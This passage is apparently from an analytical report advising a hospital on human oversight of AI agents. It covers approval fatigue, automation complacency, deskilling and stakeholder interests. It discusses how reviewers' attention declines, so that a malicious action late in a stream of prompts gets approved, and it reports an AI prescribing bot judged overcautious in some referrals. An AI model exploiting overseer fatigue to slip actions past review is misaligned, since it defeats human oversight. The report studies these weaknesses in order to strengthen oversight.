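Existing surveys disagree on the first comparison. Respondents to *Let the Agent Do It?* say they grant more freedom in controlled settings and check risky requests more closely, as the favourable reading predicts. But in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the 65 developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of seven action types. Developers who gave agents more autonomy were also no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access, as they presumably would have been if they were replacing one form of supervision with another.

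Experience with agents also does not seem to teach people to find faults. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between using agents often and fixing silent defects. Skill in the programming language did help: beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. On present evidence, the hospital should not count on clinicians becoming better overseers just by using the agent.

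### Usage records to collect

Only 20 per cent of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited what their agents did. A hospital that wants to learn from its overseers' behaviour needs to start recording before the pilot begins, and the same records would serve a bank or a law firm:

- every action the agent proposes or takes, including those that run without a prompt, with its risk and whether anyone can undo it;
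- the reason no prompt appeared, such as a rule, a personal setting or the default, and the date of any change;
- each decision, the seconds between prompt and answer, and whether the overseer opened the underlying file first;
- the reason for each refusal, separating "dangerous" from "unnecessary" and "I'll do it myself";
- each interruption, and what the agent had already done by then;
- later corrections, such as cancelled orders;
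- the number of prompts and the other work waiting at the time;
- a code for each overseer, so that analysts can follow the same person over months without seeing a name.

Standard agent logs cover only part of this. The sessions in *AgentLogs* contain the user's request, the agent's reasoning, and each tool call with its result, so they mostly record the agent's work. Timing can hint at how carefully the overseer checked that work. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the successful tasks, perhaps because they were reading. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably separate success from failure, so a hospital can do without those sensors.

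Someone also needs to grade a sample of the decisions without knowing what the overseer decided. Suppose clinicians approve 5,000 orders in a month and refuse 150, a 97 per cent approval rate. Reviewers grade all 150 refusals and find that 20 would have harmed a patient. They also grade 500 of the approved orders, chosen at random, and find three harmful ones, which suggests about 30 among the 5,000. The clinicians' estimated detection rate is 20 out of 50, or 40 per cent. With only three harmful approvals in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 20 to 75 per cent, so the hospital should grade a larger share of the approved orders it considers risky.

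## Test whether attention and skill last

A clinician may check every order in her first week with the agent but far fewer by the end of a long shift or by the following spring. A survey taken before deployment cannot measure this decline, because she hasn't yet seen the agent get five hundred orders right in a row or had to respond to its prompts while caring for other patients.

She can say that she expects trouble. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* cites a 2026 survey of US health workers in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. But the hospital committee can't use these worries to estimate how fast skills would decline or how many bad orders would get through. To support the third line of its argument, that clinicians would keep using the approval step well, the committee needs evidence from people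 who have been doing the job for a while.

### How automation complacency develops

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that automation complacency harms performance. Forty people used a PC flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine failed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

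After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it kept changing. But when monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently regardless of the routine's reliability. Complacency therefore depended on having other work to do. Participants seem to have shifted their attention from monitoring, which rarely seemed to need it, to the tracking and fuel tasks, which needed it constantly.

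A clinician running a ward is in much the same position. If one order in 1,000 is harmful and she sees 200 a shift, she will meet a harmful one about every fifth shift. All her other checks find nothing, and each takes time from a patient who needs it. Given what she has seen, it can be reasonable for her to pay less attention to the approval prompts, even though this defeats their purpose.

Better automation can make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the hospital replaces its agent with a better one, the new agent will propose fewer harmful orders, but clinicians may catch a smaller share of them. Patients could still be better off. If harmful orders fall from 10 to 2 per 1,000 and the detection rate falls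 from 50 per cent to zero, 2 harmful orders per 1,000 get through instead of 5.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review links complacency closely to automation bias, which leads people to overlook problems the system did not flag and to follow wrong advice. According to the review, training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals. These findings are discouraging for Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies partly on making overseers aware of the bias.

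The danger of an approval prompt is that the overseer answers without reading it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two hypothetical software guards that decide which of an agent's actions need human approval. One sends a reviewer five actions a day and the other sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine request, the second guard's reviewer is tired and used to clicking "Approve", so a malicious action late in the stream gets through, even though sending more actions for review looks safer. On this view, a reviewer's attention is limited and every prompt uses some of it. A large experiment published two months later measured the problem.

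### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. The testers used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

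The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier, the AI model that reviews actions in auto mode, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining counts follow from the totals:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
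|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Having a person check whatever the software lets through, a common proposal, would have added little in this experiment. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5 per cent. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people as well.

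The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell as sessions went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

This is the most direct evidence so far on whether people notice a dangerous action when they approve an AI agent's actions one by one. The overall result is precise, since sampling error alone would put the true rate for such testers between about 12 and 16 per cent. It is much less certain how well the result applies to other overseers.

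The test environment is the biggest difficulty. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Some may have recognised the command as dangerous but assumed, correctly, that it could do no harm there. A clinician who approves an order, by contrast, knows that a real patient will receive it. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful. It is hard to know which effect was stronger, so the 13.6 per cent figure could be too low or too high for developers at work.

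Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean that everyone has roughly a one-in-seven chance of catching such a command, or that about one person in seven reliably catches them and the rest never do. If everyone were equally poor at it, a hospital would need a different control, but if a few people were very good, it could give them the job. Testing each person with one dangerous command also doesn't show whether people become more careful after learning that they missed one.

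The decline within a session, from 17 to 5 per cent, compares different people, because each person faced only one dangerous command. Anthropic describes the swap as happening "partway through each session" and does not mention randomising its position. People who click quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt when careful readers are still on their twentieth. If so, the late group would contain more careless people, and the rate would drop even if nobody's attention had changed. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, and the earlier laboratory work supports it, but the experiment does not show how much of the drop it caused.

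Anthropic also has a stake in the result, because it used the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which gives some protection against bias. But Anthropic designed the test, and the clearly dangerous commands it used are the kind its classifier is built to block. Its account omits how many safe commands the testers and the classifier each refused. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent, so the 89 per cent figure by itself cannot show that the classifier is a better judge.

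The company's data on real sessions are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These users had their own work at stake, which answers part of the objection about the test environment. But users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions, so auto mode would look safer than it was if the pipeline flagged more harmless sessions in that mode. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review Claude's actions when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on.

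### The cost over a year

Suppose an organisation's overseers answer 100,000 prompts a year and one proposed action in every 1,000 is dangerous. They will face 100 dangerous actions.

| Detection rate | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 17%, testers early in a session | 17 | 83 |
| 5%, testers after 50 or more prompts | 5 | 95 |
| 89%, Anthropic's classifier | 89 | 11 |

Overseers catch 12 fewer dangerous actions a year because their attention declines. That is a large share of what they catch, but most dangerous actions would get through even if everyone stayed as alert as at the start. An organisation that only introduced breaks and shorter shifts would at best move from the second row to the first.

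At the hospital, a clinician who sees 200 prompts a shift might catch 17 per cent of the harmful orders among the first 50 prompts and 5 per cent among the other 150. Her average would be 0.25 × 17 + 0.75 × 5 = 8 per cent, or 8 of the 100 harmful orders. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that her attention holds steady until the fiftieth prompt. If a break after every 50 prompts fully restored her attention, she would return to 17 per cent each time, but Anthropic did not test whether breaks have this effect.

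She might catch more harmful orders if she were asked to review fewer orders. Suppose a filter sent her only 20 of the 200 orders, and this kept her catching 17 per cent of the harmful ones she saw. If the filter picked out 80 of the year's 100 harmful orders, she would catch about 14 instead of 8 while reading a tenth as many orders. If it picked out only 40, she would catch about 7, one fewer than without the filter. To break even, the filter would have to pick out about 47. A clinician who asks to see every order may therefore be asking for a system in which she catches fewer harmful ones, but the committee would have to measure the filter to know.

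None of these percentages comes from a hospital. Doctors may recognise a wrong drug order much more easily than professional testers recognise a destructive command, and doctors have better reasons to care.

### Cadets and the public

The best recent evidence that expertise might protect the committee's clinicians comes from Kahn and colleagues, who compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

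The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against what they saw. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Both figures include rounds where the advice was right. In the rounds where it was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for factors such as age, sex and experience with AI. By either measure, cadets were misled less than half as often as the public.

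Their training may not have been the reason. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public only 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two options. If members of the public were mostly guessing, they had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the groups also differed in nationality, motivation and many other ways. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar.

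Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that the cadets' training did not reduce their distrust of algorithms. The analysis covers 516 rounds for the cadets, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent ≈ 519). It therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and the AI agreed. This makes the 45 per cent figure hard to interpret as a measure of distrust, because cadets in those rounds had no reason to switch.

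The larger problem for the committee is that the experiment left out the conditions that produce complacency. About half of the AI's advice was wrong, so participants had no chance to learn to trust it. They judged ten aircraft, had no other tasks, and finished the survey in a median of 12 minutes. The design also could not test whether they would overlook a threat that the AI had failed to flag. Cadets may well be better than other young people at resisting bad advice when they first encounter it, but the experiment does not show whether they would still resist it after the AI had made 500 correct identifications.

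Cadets changed their answer almost twice as often when the source of the advice had supposedly been tested extensively (8.5 per cent of rounds) as when it was still being tested (4.6 per cent). This is sensible, because tested systems deserve more trust. But any agent the hospital buys will presumably arrive with good test results, and the more clinicians trust those results, the more likely they are to accept its occasional wrong order.

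This study does not really contradict the 2010 review's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias. The cadets still made errors, though fewer, and they were not randomly assigned to West Point training. For clinicians, the safest reading is that expertise helps them recognise a bad order if they check it properly, but does much less to make them check it. Similarly, most of the village doctors in China who missed tuberculosis in real patients knew what to do.

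The committee was 80 per cent confident that clinicians would keep using the approval step well. With 200 prompts a shift, 30 per cent seems more reasonable. The committee's confidence in the whole argument, already down to about 26 per cent, would then fall to about 10 per cent. A design with far fewer prompts would justify a higher figure.

### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

Relying on the AI can also cause an attentive overseer to lose the ability to judge what she sees. This loss, called deskilling, takes longer than a shift to develop, and rest does not reverse it.

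The best-known evidence in medicine comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel, then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

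The rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The true drop plausibly lies between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

The study is observational. The researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, doctors would have found fewer even with no loss of skill. The effect remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the researchers could not adjust for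 everything. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest falls, and unusually high rates tend to fall on their own.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4 per cent before the tool was introduced, although the difference could be due to chance. If doctors had become worse only when the tool was off, we would expect the rate with AI to be higher than the old rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison group had already grown dependent on it. A change in patients would also explain why the rates with and without AI were both lower than before.

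Even if the effect is real, doctors may be paying less attention rather than losing skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without AI. A doctor who has come to expect the AI's marks on the screen might look less carefully on days without them, but recover quickly if someone took the tool away for good.

A Norwegian trial tested something close to this. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

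| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so deskilling may fade once exposure ends. That gives the hospital little reassurance, because its clinicians would be in the same position as the Polish doctors. The clinicians would use the agent on most days and need their own judgement during an outage or whenever the agent was wrong.

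The Norwegian result is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. AI did not help the experienced doctors even while it was on, so they may have paid it little attention, and people can't become dependent on a tool they ignore. The statistical uncertainty for this group includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their third phase came an average of 17 months after their first, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which detection without AI did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the result reassuring.

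*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. It lists other possible explanations for that study's result, including seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients. The committee should treat deskilling as a risk to monitor, because there is too little evidence to predict its size.

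The loss of skill is in some respects clearer outside medicine. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost access to the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The magazine also describes a randomised trial in which Anthropic researchers gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. On a quiz about the task afterwards, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent, while the others averaged 67 per cent. Those with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors, which is the skill an overseer needs most.

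The engineers had failed to learn something new, rather than forgotten something they used to know. This matters for the hospital because a junior doctor who starts work after the agent arrives may never order follow-up tests unaided. She will have no old skill to fall back on, and comparing her with her own earlier performance would not reveal the problem. The hospital would have to compare her with junior doctors from before the agent arrived.

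### Kentucky judges went back to their old ways

Complacency and deskilling both make people depend more on the machine, but overseers can also come to rely on it less. Kentucky made judges consult a risk assessment, a tool that scores how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. Megan Stevenson, then a law professor at George Mason University, studied the effects. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, and rose more for defendants rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

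Anyone who stopped evaluating after those first months would have reported a large and apparently successful change. The hospital could make the same mistake with a short pilot. Its clinicians might follow the agent's proposals closely while the project was new, then return to ordering tests as they always had, refusing sound orders because they differed from habit. The hospital would pay for the agent but get few of its benefits.

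Kentucky's judges made the decision themselves and the tool only advised them, so going back to an old habit took no extra effort. A clinician who refuses an order at an approval prompt has to arrange something else, so approving is easier. People therefore seem more likely to drift towards the machine's recommendations when asked to approve them, and away from them when the system only offers advice. The committee should look for drift in both directions, because there is little evidence for either expectation.

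The judges' drift alone, like an approval rate, does not show whether their decisions got worse. If the Kentucky tool was often wrong about particular defendants, judges who overrode it more often may have been making better decisions. Finding out would have required comparing outcomes, such as missed court dates and new arrests, for the defendants on whom judge and tool disagreed.

### How to measure decline

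The most direct method is to repeatedly plant errors among the clinicians' ordinary orders. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends this for overseers of AI agents and treats a missed error as direct evidence of degraded judgement. One round of testing gives the detection rate only at that moment, so to see a decline, the hospital needs to plant comparable errors at several points in a shift and again over the following months.

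Suppose the hospital seeds faulty orders in the first week and again in the third, sixth and twelfth months. In each round, software chooses at random whether a clinician's fault comes among her first 50 prompts of the shift, in the middle or after the 150th. Random placement fixes the main weakness of the session-length comparison in Anthropic's experiment, because quick and careful clinicians are equally likely to get a late fault. Since every clinician takes part in every round, the hospital can also compare each clinician's results across rounds. A few faults per person are too few to score any individual reliably, so the hospital should pool the results across clinicians.

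Several details affect whether the numbers mean anything:

- The faults in each round should be equally difficult but not identical, because clinicians will tell each other about the ones they find. A panel of colleagues can rate the difficulty beforehand.
- Some should be obvious, such as an order for the wrong patient. Others should require clinical knowledge, such as a scan that is unsafe for someone with kidney disease.
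- The system must cancel a seeded order automatically if a clinician approves it.
- The hospital should count refusals of sound orders as well. A clinician who becomes suspicious of everything will catch more faults and also delay more care.
- Clinicians should know that seeding takes place, though not when. Anthropic's testers knew that someone was evaluating them and still missed most of the dangerous commands, so a general warning need not spoil the test.

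Seeded errors cannot easily separate lapses of attention from loss of skill, because a missed fault looks the same in both cases, so the hospital needs a second measurement. Every few months, clinicians could work through past cases without the agent, in a quiet room and with enough time. This would also give them the regular unaided practice that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends for maintaining skill. The first session has to take place before the hospital introduces the agent, because nobody can reconstruct a baseline afterwards. Budzyń and colleagues could study deskilling only because the Polish centres had records from before they introduced AI.

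| What the hospital sees | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians catch fewer faults late in a shift but recover by the next one | Fatigue | Fewer prompts, breaks, rotation |
| They catch fewer faults over the months, even early in a shift, but do as well as ever in the quiet room | Complacency | Fewer and better-chosen prompts, a reviewer with no competing work |
| They do worse in the quiet room too | Deskilling | Regular work without the agent |
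| They refuse more sound orders over the months | Drift back to old habits, or loss of trust after a bad experience | Ask them about particular refusals |
| They miss most faults from the first week | The control never worked | A different control |

These explanations are tentative. A clinician may do worse in the quiet room because she finds the exercise pointless, and results may improve after a few months because weaker overseers have left the job. Interviews and staffing records can help rule out such causes.

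The number of seeded faults can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. People in the 1993 experiment stayed more alert when the automation's reliability varied, and frequent seeded faults would make the agent seem less dependable than it is. If the hospital seeds one order in 50 during the pilot and none afterwards, clinicians will probably detect a larger share of faults in the pilot than in ordinary work. The hospital should either seed so rarely that the prompts feel normal or make seeding a permanent part of the control, at the same rate as in the pilot. Permanent seeding takes clinicians' time, and every fake order they investigate draws attention from real ones. But it would give the hospital an up-to-date detection rate, and it might keep that rate from falling.

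## Allow for the interests of everyone involved

Clinicians may ask to keep the approval step even if tests show that they miss most faulty orders, because the step can benefit them whether or not it catches errors. The hospital committee should work out what clinicians stand to gain or lose, then do the same for the company selling the agent and the managers buying it.

### What a professional has at stake

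Clinicians' most obvious interest is income, since an agent that handles follow-up alone may leave the hospital needing fewer of them. They also have an interest in status, because having the final say marks them out as the experts. A radiologist told Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, that "the human is still the gold standard". He may be right, but a radiologist has reasons to like that conclusion. People also hold on to work they enjoy, so a clinician might ask to keep the interesting diagnostic orders and give the agent the dull bookings, even if that is where it makes its worst mistakes.

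Liability can make a clinician want more oversight of an AI agent or less. She will want to see every order if the hospital blames her for whatever the agent does to her patients. But if approving an order makes her answerable for it, she may prefer to let the agent act alone and the vendor take the blame. American doctors' top priority for AI regulation in 2026 is clear liability rules, which is consistent with either preference.

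Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 workers, including five bankers who had to explain to customers the loan approvals and refusals that software had decided. Lee and colleagues call this mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry". A person in that position might reasonably ask for control, but the employer could also fix the mismatch by taking the blame. The committee should therefore ask clinicians whether they would still want the approval step if the hospital accepted responsibility for the agent's orders.

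Interests can affect what people say through deliberate lobbying or through sincere belief. A lobbyist may argue for a control while privately doubting that it works. A clinician who has spent twenty years checking orders may honestly overrate checking, because that belief suits her and nothing has forced her to question it. An anonymous survey helps with lobbying, since members of a professional association can disagree with it in private, but it doesn't correct for sincere belief, because the clinician will still give the same answer.

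### 1,500 workers and 52 AI experts

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, measured some of these stakes directly. Between January and May 2025 they surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer tasks, such as judging the risk of a loan. Workers rated only tasks they had done themselves. The team also had the tasks rated by 52 AI experts, who were researchers and developers with experience of AI agents from institutions including Stanford, MIT, Google and xAI.

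Both groups used a five-level scale of human involvement. At level 1 the AI handles the task alone, at level 3 the human and the AI are equal partners, and at level 5 the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

| Level of human involvement | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Workers chose a higher level than the experts | 47.5% |
| Both chose the same level | 26.9% |
| Workers chose a lower level than the experts | 25.6% |

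The last figure, which follows from the other two, means that on about a quarter of tasks the AI experts thought people should be more involved than the workers did. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that workers are simply protecting their own roles.

The 47.5 per cent figure is also weaker evidence of what workers want than it seems. Shao and colleagues call the workers' rating their "desired" level, but they asked workers "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" to complete the task effectively. Workers were therefore judging what the task requires, which may be more involvement than they want.

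Workers did answer a separate question about how much they wanted an AI to do the whole task for them. The average answer was above the midpoint for 46.1 per cent of tasks. Desire for automation correlated at −0.22 with fear of losing one's job and at −0.28 with enjoyment of the task. Both correlations are in the direction one would expect from self-interest, but they are weak, accounting for only about 5 and 8 per cent of the variation. The order of the questions may even have strengthened them, because workers were asked about job loss and enjoyment immediately before automation. But Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have hidden their real views because they worried about job security or surveillance.

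Other results from the survey are also hard to explain by income alone. Workers with more than ten years' experience wanted automation slightly more than those with one or two years. When the researchers asked people how they imagined using AI, 28 per cent expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of those, 45 per cent doubted that AI was accurate or reliable, and 23 per cent feared that it would replace them.

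The AI experts are not a neutral standard either. People who build agents benefit from demand for them, and some of these experts worked for companies that sell AI. They also know less about the jobs than the workers do. A developer who thinks an AI could approve a loan may not realise how much of the work is calming a nervous applicant. The experts' agreement with one another on human involvement was only 0.51, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Researchers often treat 0.67 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. When workers ask for more human involvement than experts think necessary, either group could be wrong.

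### Workers who did not want to look dependent on AI

People may protect their reputation, which is a kind of status, even when doing so makes their work worse. For the field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers to categorise images. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. The best performers could return for another session at double pay, and feedback from a human resources specialist guided the choice of who returned.

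The specialist would see each worker's final accuracy and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Everyone knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was instructed to judge only how accurate each worker would be next time.

Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 per cent of cases when their use of it was private and 26.2 per cent when it was visible, and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. Workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but were no more accurate on them. Telling another group that the specialist already knew of their strong track record did not solve the problem.

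Their fear was realistic. Almog later rehired some of the workers to rate others and tied the raters' pay to the accuracy of the person they would be paired with. The raters penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. Since this bias could cost them money, it was probably sincere.

Almog studied whether people follow advice, not how much control they wanted, and sorting images for a stranger is very different from treating patients. But a clinician who approves every order may worry that colleagues will see her as a rubber stamp, and refuse a few sound orders to look independent. She may ask for an approval step for the same reason, since asking for it shows confidence in her own judgement. A hospital can reduce this pressure by hiding individual approval rates from managers and judging the approval step by pooled results.

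### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI chatbot made by Doctronic, a health technology company, renews prescriptions. It checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health, then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for chronic conditions, but is not allowed to change a treatment or prescribe controlled substances.

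Utah waived some of its rules for 12 months, on terms set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The trial starts with per-action approval and then relaxes review in stages. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it has been sent, and then they check 5 to 10 per cent each month.

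Doctors' organisations objected. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme. In a letter signed by 11 members, all doctors or physician assistants, the board argued that each renewal requires a fresh look at the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The board learned of the programme only after it went live, and alleged that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden patient safety.

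The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that medical professionals had vetted the plan, that a doctor was already reviewing every renewal, and that the state had no interest in any company's finances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's later *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that ordinary renewals often get little individual attention, because a covering clinician works through a queue of requests. The office concedes that such comparisons are not a complete defence, since a patient's recent records matter most in chronic illness.

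Each side questioned the other's motives. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, attributed the resistance to economic interests and worries about jobs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The institute has its own agenda, since many state bills to license AI medical services follow its template. Meier's explanation is also less convincing because Doctronic's proposal to Utah says that renewals take up doctors' time and contribute to burnout. Doctors who find renewals a burden would gain by giving them up. They might still fear the precedent, since Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz hopes that its AI will take over many routine tasks, including ordering and analysing tests.

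The committee doesn't have to decide who was sincere, because some of the doctors' objections could be checked. The board's chair, Alan Smith, pointed out that the list included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding. The state's AI office wanted the trial to continue, but it found merit in the objections. In May it proposed regular visits to a doctor and screening questions about bleeding before each renewal of three such drugs. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, after members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about that class of drugs.

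TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results of the first five months as percentages. For every 100 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| What the AI did | What the reviewing doctor thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Agreed | 19 |
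| Passed the case to a doctor | Thought this overcautious | 9 |

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, a second doctor reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, and usually thought the renewal was fine. In about 2 of every 100 requests, neither doctor was satisfied. But the article mentions no second review of the renewals that the first doctor approved, and reviewing only the cases where the first doctor wanted more information can only raise the rate of agreement.

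The board can cite these numbers to show that doctors wanted to know more in about one in eleven of the renewals that the AI recommended. The State of Utah's slides for the board, *Healthcare AI*, emphasise that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. Neither side can show whether the doctors' approval prevented harm. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They judged each case on information that the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss something it had failed to ask about. The state has started an independent evaluation.

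### Anaesthesiologists and the Sedasys machine

An older dispute shows how hard it is to separate a safety argument from a commercial one. Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys machine gave patients propofol, a sedative, during colonoscopies and similar examinations. It monitored their breathing and oxygen, and reduced or stopped the drug if it detected problems. The FDA rejected the machine in 2010, then approved it in 2013 for healthy adults, on condition that an anaesthesia professional was immediately available.

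Anaesthesiologists had opposed approval, arguing that someone trained to rescue a patient who became too deeply sedated should be present. Propofol can quickly take a patient from light sedation into general anaesthesia, in which breathing may stop, and no drug reverses its effects. The company and its supporters argued that the machine could provide light sedation safely and for much less than an anaesthesiologist would charge. In the main trial, with about 1,000 patients, those sedated by the machine had fewer problems with low oxygen than those given older sedatives.

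Anaesthesiologists stood to lose fees for a common procedure if hospitals adopted Sedasys, and Johnson & Johnson stood to profit from selling it. The trial compared Sedasys with older drugs given by the endoscopy team, but the dispute was about whether it could replace an anaesthesiologist giving propofol. Even a sound result in the machine's favour could therefore leave the specialists' objection unanswered. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in 2016 after poor sales. That doesn't show that the anaesthesiologists were right about safety, because a safe machine can fail when it saves hospitals too little money, or when the people whose income it threatens influence whether hospitals use it.

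### Vendors and employers

Vendors need the same scrutiny as professionals. A product that interrupts people less is easier to sell, and the vendor often owns the only data on whether the interruptions were useful. Anthropic designed the experiment it used to justify replacing approval prompts with its own classifier. Doctronic supplies the monthly reports that Utah relies on. The company's proposal to the state cited its own study, in which its AI and human clinicians made the same top diagnosis in 81 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases, but diagnosing a new illness is a different task from renewing a prescription. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

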